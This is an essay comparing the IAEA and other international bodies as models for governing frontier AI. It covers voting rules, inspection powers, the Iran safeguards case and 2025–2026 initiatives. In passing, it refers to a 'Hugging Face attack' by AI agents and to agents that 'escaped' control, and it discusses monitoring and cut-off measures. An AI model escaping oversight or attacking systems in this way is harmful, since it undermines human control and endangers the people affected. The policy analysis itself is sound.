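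## How the IAEA is governed, and what an AI version would copy

A national regulator cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in another country. People who want international AI rules often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear organisation in Vienna. It started work in 1957 and has 180 member states, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025).

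The IAEA does two jobs that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often merge. It publishes safety standards, which are mostly advice. It also inspects countries to verify that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. These inspections, called safeguards, are binding only on countries that have signed agreements accepting them.

### Who decides what

The IAEA's Statute, the treaty that created the agency, divides power among an assembly of all members, a smaller board and a chief executive.

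| | General Conference | Board of Governors | Director General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every member state, with one vote each | 35 member states, with one vote each | One person, who heads the staff |
| Main powers | Elects 22 of the Board's members, admits new states, approves the budget and the choice of Director General, amends the Statute | Runs the agency, appoints the Director General, proposes the budget, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement | Hires and directs the staff, and passes inspectors' findings to the Board |
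| Majority needed | Half of the votes cast, or two-thirds for the budget, amendments and suspending a member | Half of the votes cast, or two-thirds for the budget and the choice of Director General | None, but the Board can give orders |

The Conference meets once a year and can discuss anything the agency does, but the Board makes most of the important decisions. The Conference cannot rule that a state has breached its obligations. It can approve the Board's budget or send it back with recommendations, but cannot write its own budget.

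States join the Board by two routes. In the first, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", judged partly on their production of raw materials such as uranium. If one of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice this fills 13 seats for one-year terms, and the leading nuclear countries are designated again every year.

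The Conference elects the other 22 members for two years. Five seats belong to Latin America, four each to Western Europe and Africa, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and one each to the Far East and to South East Asia and the Pacific. The remaining two seats are each shared by a group of regions. An elected state cannot hold the same kind of seat for two terms in a row.

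The Board therefore chooses more than a third of the next Board, and because the Statute doesn't define "most advanced", it also decides what that means. This gives the countries with the most expertise a nearly permanent place without giving any of them a veto. Together, the 22 elected states could outvote the 13 designated ones on anything that needs only a simple majority, but they would be two votes short of two-thirds of a full Board.

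This arrangement is very hard to change. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Conference, and then two-thirds of all members must accept it under their own constitutions. The Conference approved a larger Board of 43 seats in October 1999, but about 25 years later too few states had accepted the change for it to take effect.

The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. The Statute requires only a simple majority but lets the Board require a larger one, and the Board has chosen two-thirds. In March 2009 the Board failed to elect either Yukiya Amano of Japan or Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. Amano won in July by 23 votes to 11, reaching two-thirds only because one state abstained.

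The Statute lists no causes for which the Board may dismiss a Director General, so a Director General has less formal protection than American nuclear commissioners had before 2025. The main protection is the difficulty of getting so many governments to agree. Mohamed ElBaradei disputed the Bush administration's claims about Iraq's nuclear programme before the 2003 invasion. The administration wanted him out when his second term ended in 2005, but it couldn't find enough support on the Board, and he served a third term. But twelve states, just over a third of the Board, can block a reappointment, so a Director General who wants another term has a reason not to annoy any large group of Board members.

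Member states also promise not to influence the staff, who may not take instructions from any government. An AI agency would need a similar rule, and probably one against influence from companies, because many of its inspectors would have worked for the developers they inspect.

### Standards that advise and inspections that bind

Committees of national experts draft the IAEA's safety standards, and member states comment on the drafts. The Board approves the main requirements, and the Director General can issue the more detailed guides. The agency must apply the standards to its own operations and to projects that use its help. Under the Statute, it can apply them elsewhere only if a state asks. Many countries copy the standards into national law, but the agency can't make them do so.

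Japan's experience shows how little an IAEA review can achieve. An IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007, at the country's invitation, and advised the government to clarify the regulator's role. The regulator was still inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the tsunami reached Fukushima four years later. The IAEA had no power to order a change or close a reactor it thought was unsafe.

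Safeguards have more legal force, although the Statute alone doesn't let inspectors into a country that hasn't agreed to safeguards. Most countries that have agreed did so through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty requires every member state without nuclear weapons to sign an IAEA safeguards agreement covering all of its nuclear material. The state declares what it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts.

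A state can also sign an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places outside its declared plants at short notice. The IAEA introduced it in 1997, after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept IAEA inspections. They have volunteered some civilian sites of their own choosing. The inspectors' strongest rights therefore apply to countries that have promised not to build a bomb. An AI agency with the same exemption couldn't require inspections in the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers are based.

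### Iran, from the first samples to the Security Council

Under the Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach, and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state still doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for equipment back, and the Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every country has to follow.

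Iran's case began when inspectors took samples in 2019 and 2020 at three places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites, and found man-made uranium particles at each (IAEA, 2025). They didn't visit a fourth place because earlier cleaning and levelling had left nothing worth sampling.

Rafael Grossi, the Director General, spent the next five years asking Iran to explain the particles. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate. Grossi then gave the Board a full assessment, summarised in his statement of 9 June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). He concluded that the three places had been part of a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had either not answered his questions or given answers that were not technically credible. He couldn't tell whether some of the material was still hidden.

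Three days later the Board found Iran in non-compliance. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. Abstentions don't count towards the total, so four votes in favour would have been enough to pass the resolution. The resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), postponed the decision on when to report Iran to the Security Council.

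| Date of vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated the finding and demanded access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Iran responded to the first vote within hours by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating when the Board met, so the vote did not necessarily cause the war.

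The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation (Grossi's November 2026 report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak). Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed that September on a way to restart inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal after the Board's November vote (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

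Nearly fifteen months passed between the finding and the report to the Security Council. Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which sponsored the September resolution, called the report a "mandatory obligation" that the Board had repeatedly deferred to give Iran more time. They argued in a joint statement that none of the delays had improved Iran's cooperation (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Board may have been right to leave room for diplomacy, but it treated a duty in the Statute as a choice, and no one could force it to act sooner.

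Under the Statute, a state that owes the agency two years of contributions loses its vote. In September, one of the 35 board members could not vote because it was in arrears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

The Security Council discussed Iran on 27 October but could do little more, because Russia and China can veto sanctions and had both voted against sending it the case. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The Statute's procedure was the same both times, but in 2006 the five permanent members were willing to act together.

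UN sanctions had already returned by another route. The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any party to the deal complain that Iran was breaking it. Sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September (United Nations, *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*). An AI treaty could borrow this idea, but it has limits. China and Russia say the sanctions have no legal basis, and they have blocked the work of the committee that oversees them (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

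Iran argues that the strikes have made safe inspections "materially impossible", and that the countries that bombed its sites are now using the disruption against it. The four Western governments answer that Grossi sees no technical reason why inspectors cannot return. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. At the IAEA's last count, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the agency can no longer say where it is.

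The inspectors did their job well, detecting a programme that had ended more than fifteen years earlier. Deciding what to do about it was slow and depended on governments with their own interests. This weakness would be worse in an AI agency that reported to the Security Council, because the two countries with the most advanced developers both have vetoes and either could block any action against its own companies.

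### What the AI proposals would copy

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence*, said the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies released and secured the systems.

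This would be a much stronger body than the IAEA. IAEA inspectors cannot test a French reactor against the agency's safety standards without France's permission, and the IAEA cannot stop a company from switching on a reactor. The essay proposed safety standards that would be binding, as the IAEA's safeguards are, and gave the AI agency powers that belong to national regulators in nuclear energy. It didn't explain who would appoint the AI agency's leaders, or whether its inspectors could enter a data centre or a company's offices, or only examine a copy of the model.

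The American-led forum that Altman later proposed in the Financial Times is closer to an alliance, and the United States would presumably have the most say over who ran it. Russia and China could not veto a decision to cut off a country that refused to comply, but other countries might see certification as a way for the United States to protect its own companies. Altman's plan is also much clearer about the penalty than about what inspectors could enter beforehand.

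In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals and designed their own treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

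Each government would presumably keep appointing the head of its own national institute. This would avoid a fight over a single Director General and use existing testers, but it would also carry over the weaknesses of national appointments. For example, the Commerce Department could replace the head of the American institute to change one of the votes on whether to pause an American model. The auditors would formally have broad access, because an information security audit requires them to see how a company stores and protects its models as well as how the models behave.

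The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a hundredth of the threshold for membership in Thomas's self-regulatory organisation. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent (16 can fit in two servers) would have to keep them in declared places where inspectors could monitor their use. Inspectors could also investigate sites suspected of holding undeclared chips.

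Member governments would control this coalition, and in practice the two leading ones would have to approve of whoever ran its inspections. MIRI's plan is closer to IAEA safeguards than the other proposals are, because it would track a physical ingredient and try to verify that nobody is using it for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a frontier model was safe, because the treaty would ban new ones. The drawback is a halt to most frontier development, and MIRI's researchers admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

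### Uranium and AI models

Safeguards work partly because inspectors can weigh nuclear material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, about ten times that amount. This matches Grossi's warning that the stockpile could make as many as ten bombs.

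There is no comparable unit for a dangerous AI model. Computing power is the usual substitute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. A small model can also be more dangerous than a large one if it was specially trained in a skill such as hacking.

Uranium is also hard to copy, so inspectors who lose track of a container still have only one to find. A trained model is a file that can fit on a few hard drives, and a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. An inspector who returned after a week might find nothing missing and have no idea how many copies existed.

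Physical traces helped to expose Iran's programme long after it had ended. A training run leaves electricity bills, chip purchase records and computer logs, but the owner can delete or falsify the logs, and inspectors who arrived afterwards would learn very little from the room where the computers ran. An AI agency would need to monitor training runs as they happened, or rely more on whistleblowers.

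### Chips and data centres

The analogy works better for AI hardware than for AI models. Advanced AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers. TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are difficult to hide from satellites and power companies. An agency could ask states to declare their chips, compare the declarations with the factories' sales records, and send inspectors to count them.

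The IAEA even has a precedent for dealing with Taiwan's unusual legal position. Taiwan isn't a member, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but the agency inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement that involves the United States.

Counting chips would not show what they were being used for. The same data centre can train a frontier model, predict the weather or run a chatbot for millions of people. Inspectors would need a way to check the work without copying the customers' data or the developer's trade secrets. Researchers have proposed several methods, such as rerunning a sample of the calculations or building monitoring into the chips, but no one has used them between governments that distrust each other. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A chip agency might therefore stop a country from building a model like the one behind the Hugging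 Face attack, but it would be much less likely to notice another attack by agents that already existed.

Governments can promise to let inspectors into nuclear plants because they own many of them and license the rest. Most AI data centres belong to private companies, and few countries license what happens inside them. But a government can pass a law requiring companies to admit inspectors, as countries with privately owned reactors already do. The harder problem is that a government may not want foreign inspectors in a data centre that its military also uses.

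### What countries would get in return

The IAEA grew out of a trade in which countries that accepted inspection could get help with reactors, medicine and research. President Eisenhower proposed an agency in 1953 that would help other countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and the Statute still requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to the world. The NPT broadened the trade. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament.

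This trade made the agency a promoter as well as an inspector, a combination that Congress rejected for American nuclear regulation in 1974. The conflict between the two roles is milder at the IAEA, because its safeguards inspectors look for secret weapons work rather than decide whether a profitable reactor is safe. It would be more serious at an AI agency that both tested commercial models and spread access to them.

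It is less clear what an AI agency could offer. Much of the world can already use capable models over the internet, and anyone can download open ones such as Kimi K3. The most valuable things it could still offer are large numbers of advanced chips and early access to the best models. These might persuade Brazil or Indonesia to accept inspectors, but they would do little to persuade China, which has its own frontier models, or the United States, which already controls much of what the agency would hand out. The two countries whose agreement matters most would need a different reason to join, most likely fear of what the other was building or of losing control of their own systems.

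### The case for copying it anyway

Defenders of an IAEA for AI can answer that critics are comparing a new idea with an agency that has had almost seventy years to develop. The IAEA had very few inspections to carry out in 1957. The NPT came more than a decade later, and inspectors got the Additional Protocol only after Iraq had deceived them. Nobody knew at the start how to verify an entire country's nuclear material either, and if governments had waited for perfect methods, they would have had no agency to improve.

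They can also point to the results. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances, cost and American pressure explain some of that, but inspections made it easier for a country to give up the bomb without worrying that its neighbour was secretly building one. Even in Iran, where enforcement failed, the inspectors gave governments a shared, detailed account of what Iran had not explained. After the Hugging Face attack, no international body could do the same, and the public had to wait for investigators OpenAI had chosen.

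The IAEA's history is a good argument for starting an agency with modest powers, such as investigating serious incidents and keeping a register of the largest data centres, but a weaker one for relying on such an agency to control frontier models soon. The IAEA took forty years to get its best inspection powers, and it got them because a country had already cheated. AI developers release new models every few months, and a single failure could cause harm before governments amended the agency's treaty.

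The nuclear powers also never let the IAEA count their warheads. To verify cuts to their missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties with each other, starting in 1987, and sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. If the United States and China ever agree to limit frontier AI, they may well prefer that method. Each government could choose and dismiss its own inspectors, and the other 178 members of an agency the size of the IAEA would have no say in the agreement.

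## Which states decide in an international AI body, and how they vote

If the United States and China alone negotiated limits on frontier AI, every other government would be affected without having a say. Alternatively, an international body could be open to every state. A small group can agree quickly, and its members already have the chips, testers and companies they need to carry out a decision. But its decisions don't bind other states, and a developer can move to one of them. An open body leaves few states outside, but with about 190 members it can't wait for everyone to agree, so it has to vote. A majority of states with no frontier developer could then outvote the state that has several, and that state could ignore the decision or leave.

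Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wants to use both the UN and smaller groups of states. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), he regards the UN as broad and sees the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the larger G20 as more focused places to advance talks. Voting rules can also narrow the gap between open bodies and selective clubs by giving powerful states more say in an open body or giving outsiders a reason to follow a club's decisions.

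### Aviation: three kinds of seat

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency that sets standards for international flights. Its 193 member states elect a council of 36 every three years, in three separate ballots. The first fills 11 seats with states "of chief importance in air transport". The second fills 12 with states that contribute most to facilities such as air traffic control. The third fills 13 with states from regions that would otherwise be unrepresented.

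The outgoing IAEA Board designates the member states most advanced in nuclear technology for seats on the next Board, but at ICAO even the leading aviation states must win election to the Council. Russia lost its Council seat in 2022, months after it invaded Ukraine, and failed to win it back in 2025. Under the same rule, an AI body's members could vote out the United States or China during a dispute unrelated to AI.

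The council needs a two-thirds majority, or 24 votes, to adopt a standard. The 11 aviation powers would therefore need two allies to block one, while the 13 regional members could do so by all voting together. An adopted standard then goes to every member state and takes effect unless a majority of them object.

A state that can't or won't follow a standard must "file a difference", which means telling ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members. The state remains a member in good standing, but other countries don't have to admit aircraft or pilots whose certificates fall short of the standard. An airline that wants to land abroad therefore has a strong reason to want its government to comply, even though no one can force it to.

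An AI body could copy this fairly easily. A government might declare that it tests models for help with cyberattacks but not for help with biological weapons, and other governments could then decide whether to allow those models into their markets. The right to differ would make it much easier for a reluctant government to join. This arrangement would work less well for open-weight models, because border controls can't stop people from downloading them.

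### The IMF: votes by economic weight

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which depends mainly on the size and openness of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in and accounts for most of its votes. Each member also receives the same number of "basic votes", which together make up about 5.5% of the total. The United States has about 16.5% of all votes and China about 6%.

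Most IMF decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but the most important ones, such as changing the quotas, need 85% of all votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so the other 190 members can't pass these decisions without it. The IMF's rules don't explicitly give the United States a veto. Any group of members with more than 15% of the votes can also block these decisions, and the countries of the European Union could do so if they voted together.

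In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to move votes towards China and other fast-growing economies, but the change needed American consent, which Congress didn't give until December 2015. An AI body that weighted votes would have to revise the weights much more often, since a country's share of frontier AI can change within a year or two. Any state with a veto would have to agree to each revision, including those that reduced its own votes.

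### Money laundering: consensus inside, lists for outsiders

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. The FATF has about 40 members and no founding treaty. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice means they keep talking until the remaining objectors give up or are too few to hold out. According to press reports from February 2018, China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to putting Pakistan on a list of countries with weak controls. Turkey was the last objector, and Pakistan went on the list that June.

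Members review one another's laws and enforcement, and the FATF publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses. The FATF asks governments to take extra precautions or countermeasures against countries on the "blacklist", which has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Neither list is legally binding, but banks consult both. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

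More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the FATF's rules, though most have no vote of their own on them. They follow the rules because international payments pass through banks in member countries. A club of AI powers would have a similar hold over countries that needed its chips, cloud computing or best models.

The FATF's weakness is that its members can protect one another. They suspended Russia in 2023 but didn't put it on the grey or black list, although Ukraine repeatedly asked them to. A club of the states that host most frontier AI developers would find it much easier to list a small country with a careless regulator than one of its own members.

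### If votes followed computing power

An AI body that allocated votes as the IMF does would need a measure other than national income, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems and found about 75% of the total performance in the United States and 15% in China, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

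Suppose the body has 100 member states and divides its votes in those proportions. The table shows what each could do under five rules. Under the last two rules, no state may have more than 40% of the votes, and the remaining states share the other 60% in proportion to their computing power. This gives China 36% and the other 98 states 24% between them.

| Votes needed to pass a decision | United States alone | China alone | The other 98 states together |
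|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the weighted votes | Can pass or block anything | Can do neither | Can do neither |
| 85% of the weighted votes | Can block | Might be able to block | Can do neither |
| More than half of the weighted votes and more than half of the states | Can block | Can do neither | Can block |
| More than half, with a 40% cap | Can do neither | Can do neither | Can do neither |
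| Two-thirds, with a 40% cap | Can block | Can block | Can do neither |

Under the first rule, the votes of the other 99 states cannot change the outcome. The third rule, a double majority, fixes much of this. The United States could still block anything, because the other members have only a quarter of the weighted votes, but it would need 50 other states to pass anything. Similarly, amending the IMF's founding treaty requires the approval of three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes.

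The United States would probably not accept less than a veto, and China would be very unlikely to join a body in which only the United States had one. The last rule gives both countries a veto and also lets them pass a decision together without the support of any other state. This makes it the most realistic of the five rules, but the least attractive to the other 98 states.

Under the second rule, if China had exactly 15% of the votes, the other states could just reach 85% without it, but at 15.1% China would have a veto. The dataset isn't precise enough to distinguish between these shares. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and Chinese systems are particularly hard to count.

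The figures also count computers by location rather than by owner. If Microsoft built a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would gain votes, even though an American company could decide what to run there. The body would also be rewarding states for building more computing power, when it might one day have to limit that growth.

### Certifying governments instead of companies

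Members also have to decide what they vote on. Few governments would let foreigners vote on whether one of their companies may release a model. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would avoid such votes by certifying countries rather than companies.

The organisation would first agree on minimum standards for national regulation of civilian AI. It would then check whether each country's laws and regulator met them, and certify the country if they did. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. To push countries to meet the standards, member states would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

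Aviation already has a similar system. In June 2015 ICAO publicly warned of serious safety problems at Thailand's aviation regulator. That December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand rebuilt its regulator, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. But the United States didn't restore the rating until 2025, so a country can satisfy the international body and still have to persuade a government that controls access to its own market.

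The plan's practical advantages are that international inspectors wouldn't need to see a developer's secrets and governments could leave out their military systems. Its main weakness is that a country can have good laws and a poor regulator. The FATF ran into this problem and in 2013 began to rate whether a country's measures worked, as well as whether the right laws existed. Doing the same for AI would mean examining actual decisions about specific models, which would again require inspectors to see developers' secrets.

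Member states would govern the International AI Organization, as they govern ICAO and the FATF, two of the bodies Trager and colleagues modelled it on. An assembly like ICAO's could elect a council that refused to certify the United States, but if the organization decided by consensus, as the FATF does, it would be very hard to refuse any member.

The refusal is a realistic possibility. The United States has no federal law that requires developers to test frontier models, so an honest auditor would probably have to fail the country. The other members would then have to ban American AI products, which their own companies use every day. Few members could do without those products, whereas banning AI from a small uncertified country would hardly affect them.

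Altman's American-led forum would also certify countries, whereas the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors examine developers. Auditing developers is more intrusive, but it would be more likely to catch a dangerous model in a country whose regulator looked excellent on paper.

### What exists so far

Governments started several international AI initiatives between 2024 and 2026. None of them can give a developer or a government a binding order.

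| Initiative | United States | China | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Voted against its members | Voted for them | Reports |
| September 2026 call for control | Has not signed | Has not signed | A request that UN members explore a new institution |
| Network of national AI institutes | Member | Not a member | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign | Promises about testing and disclosure |
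| US–China dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | A channel for AI incidents |
| Britain's planned G20 agreement | G20 member | G20 member | Nothing before November 2027 |

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to the panel and asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United Nations record shows that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

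That vote shows that an open body like the Assembly can appoint a panel over American objections, but American companies don't have to show the panel anything.

The panel has at least been quick to publish. In its 21 September brief on the Hugging Face attack, it found that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI systems could do. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that the panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on agents' tools and a way to cut off agents that behave dangerously.

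One of the 40 members, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had recommended keeping people with current industry or government ties off the main expert committee and letting up to three people with industry ties into each working group. The UN's looser approach brings in people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models, but it also lets a developer's employee help write reports about the industry.

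Morse and colleagues also wanted a council of 40 states above the experts, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to election. By custom, countries with leading AI developers would always have a seat. The council could change the experts' wording only by a two-thirds vote, but any state could record its disagreement in a footnote, much as an ICAO member files a difference. The UN set up its panel without such a council. Governments therefore can't weaken the reports, but they also find it easier to ignore conclusions they never approved.

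Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call for control of frontier models on the same day as the panel's brief. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission backed it at launch, and a 21st country had joined by the next day. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

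The statement doesn't say how such an institution would vote or where the thresholds would be. Stubb would personally like something like the IAEA within the UN, but he left the form open so that governments suspicious of the UN wouldn't reject it for that reason alone. That didn't win over the biggest AI powers. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

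Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he instead calls for the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. He is right that this would be faster, but it would do little for a country such as Kenya, which signed the call and has no frontier developer to prosecute.

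The network of national AI institutes is smaller and more technical. It started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and test models together. Most have no power over developers even at home, so a joint finding that a model is dangerous would have no legal effect in most member countries.

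The Paris call of November 2026 relies on this network. The signatories promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in one public place, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement gave no timetable. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting but stressed that states could choose different ways to oversee models.

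The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments also plan regular talks. A warning from one government to the other could be very valuable if agents escaped again, but the deal gives neither side a right to inspect anything and doesn't include other countries.

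The UN Security Council is the only existing forum that could bind every state. It held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September, under a French chair. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Because the United States has a veto, this position ruled out a binding resolution for now.

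### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, wants the G20 to agree on an AI "compact". The G20 includes the United States, China and India, and its members represent most of the world's economy. Burnham hopes its leaders will ratify the agreement in Manchester in November 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. He has named four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and widely shared benefits.

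The model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham told the UN that small working groups drew up principles during that response for each country to put into effect. As part of that response, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate the rules for banks and markets. The board works by consensus, and its charter creates no legal duties. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Mark Carney, who chaired the board for seven years before he became Canada's prime minister, has talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board for AI.

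An AI version of that board could include both the United States and China without asking either to ratify a treaty, but it would probably be slow. Central bankers and supervisors agreed on the last major part of their post-crisis rules for banks in 2017, and American regulators still hadn't adopted it eight years later.

The G20 has no charter to protect an unpopular member. Trump announced in November 2025 that he wouldn't invite South Africa to the 2026 summit. A host could do the same to a country that was about to object to an AI agreement.

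Burnham needs American and Chinese agreement, and few people know what form the compact will take, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on Politico's reporting. If both countries stayed out, Britain would end up with a group similar to the one that signed the September statement.

Burnham admits that the world can't wait until November 2027, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Countries in the network of institutes could agree on a common form for reporting incidents well before then, and the G20 could adopt it later.

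### Whether China should be a member

China has sometimes joined international statements on AI that the United States refused to sign. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was among 61 countries that signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain did not (Aktuálně.cz, *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*). China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain in 2023, but China was absent from the second day, which Britain reserved for a small group of countries "with shared values" (Star Tribune, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).

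The main reason to include China is that its frontier developers would gain on their competitors whenever a club without China delayed a release. David Sacks argues against regulating American models because the US could fall behind China, but that risk is at least as good a reason to regulate both countries' models together. Leaving China out could also split the world's standards in two, because China already has its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

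The reasons to exclude it are mostly about secrets and trust. A test report that explains how a model breaks into power stations would be useful to Chinese intelligence, and American officials would be reluctant to write it down if Chinese officials could read it. Under consensus, China could also block decisions or demand advanced chips in return for its vote. Other members would find it difficult to tell whether Chinese laboratories were following the rules. (Beijing could say all of this about the United States.)

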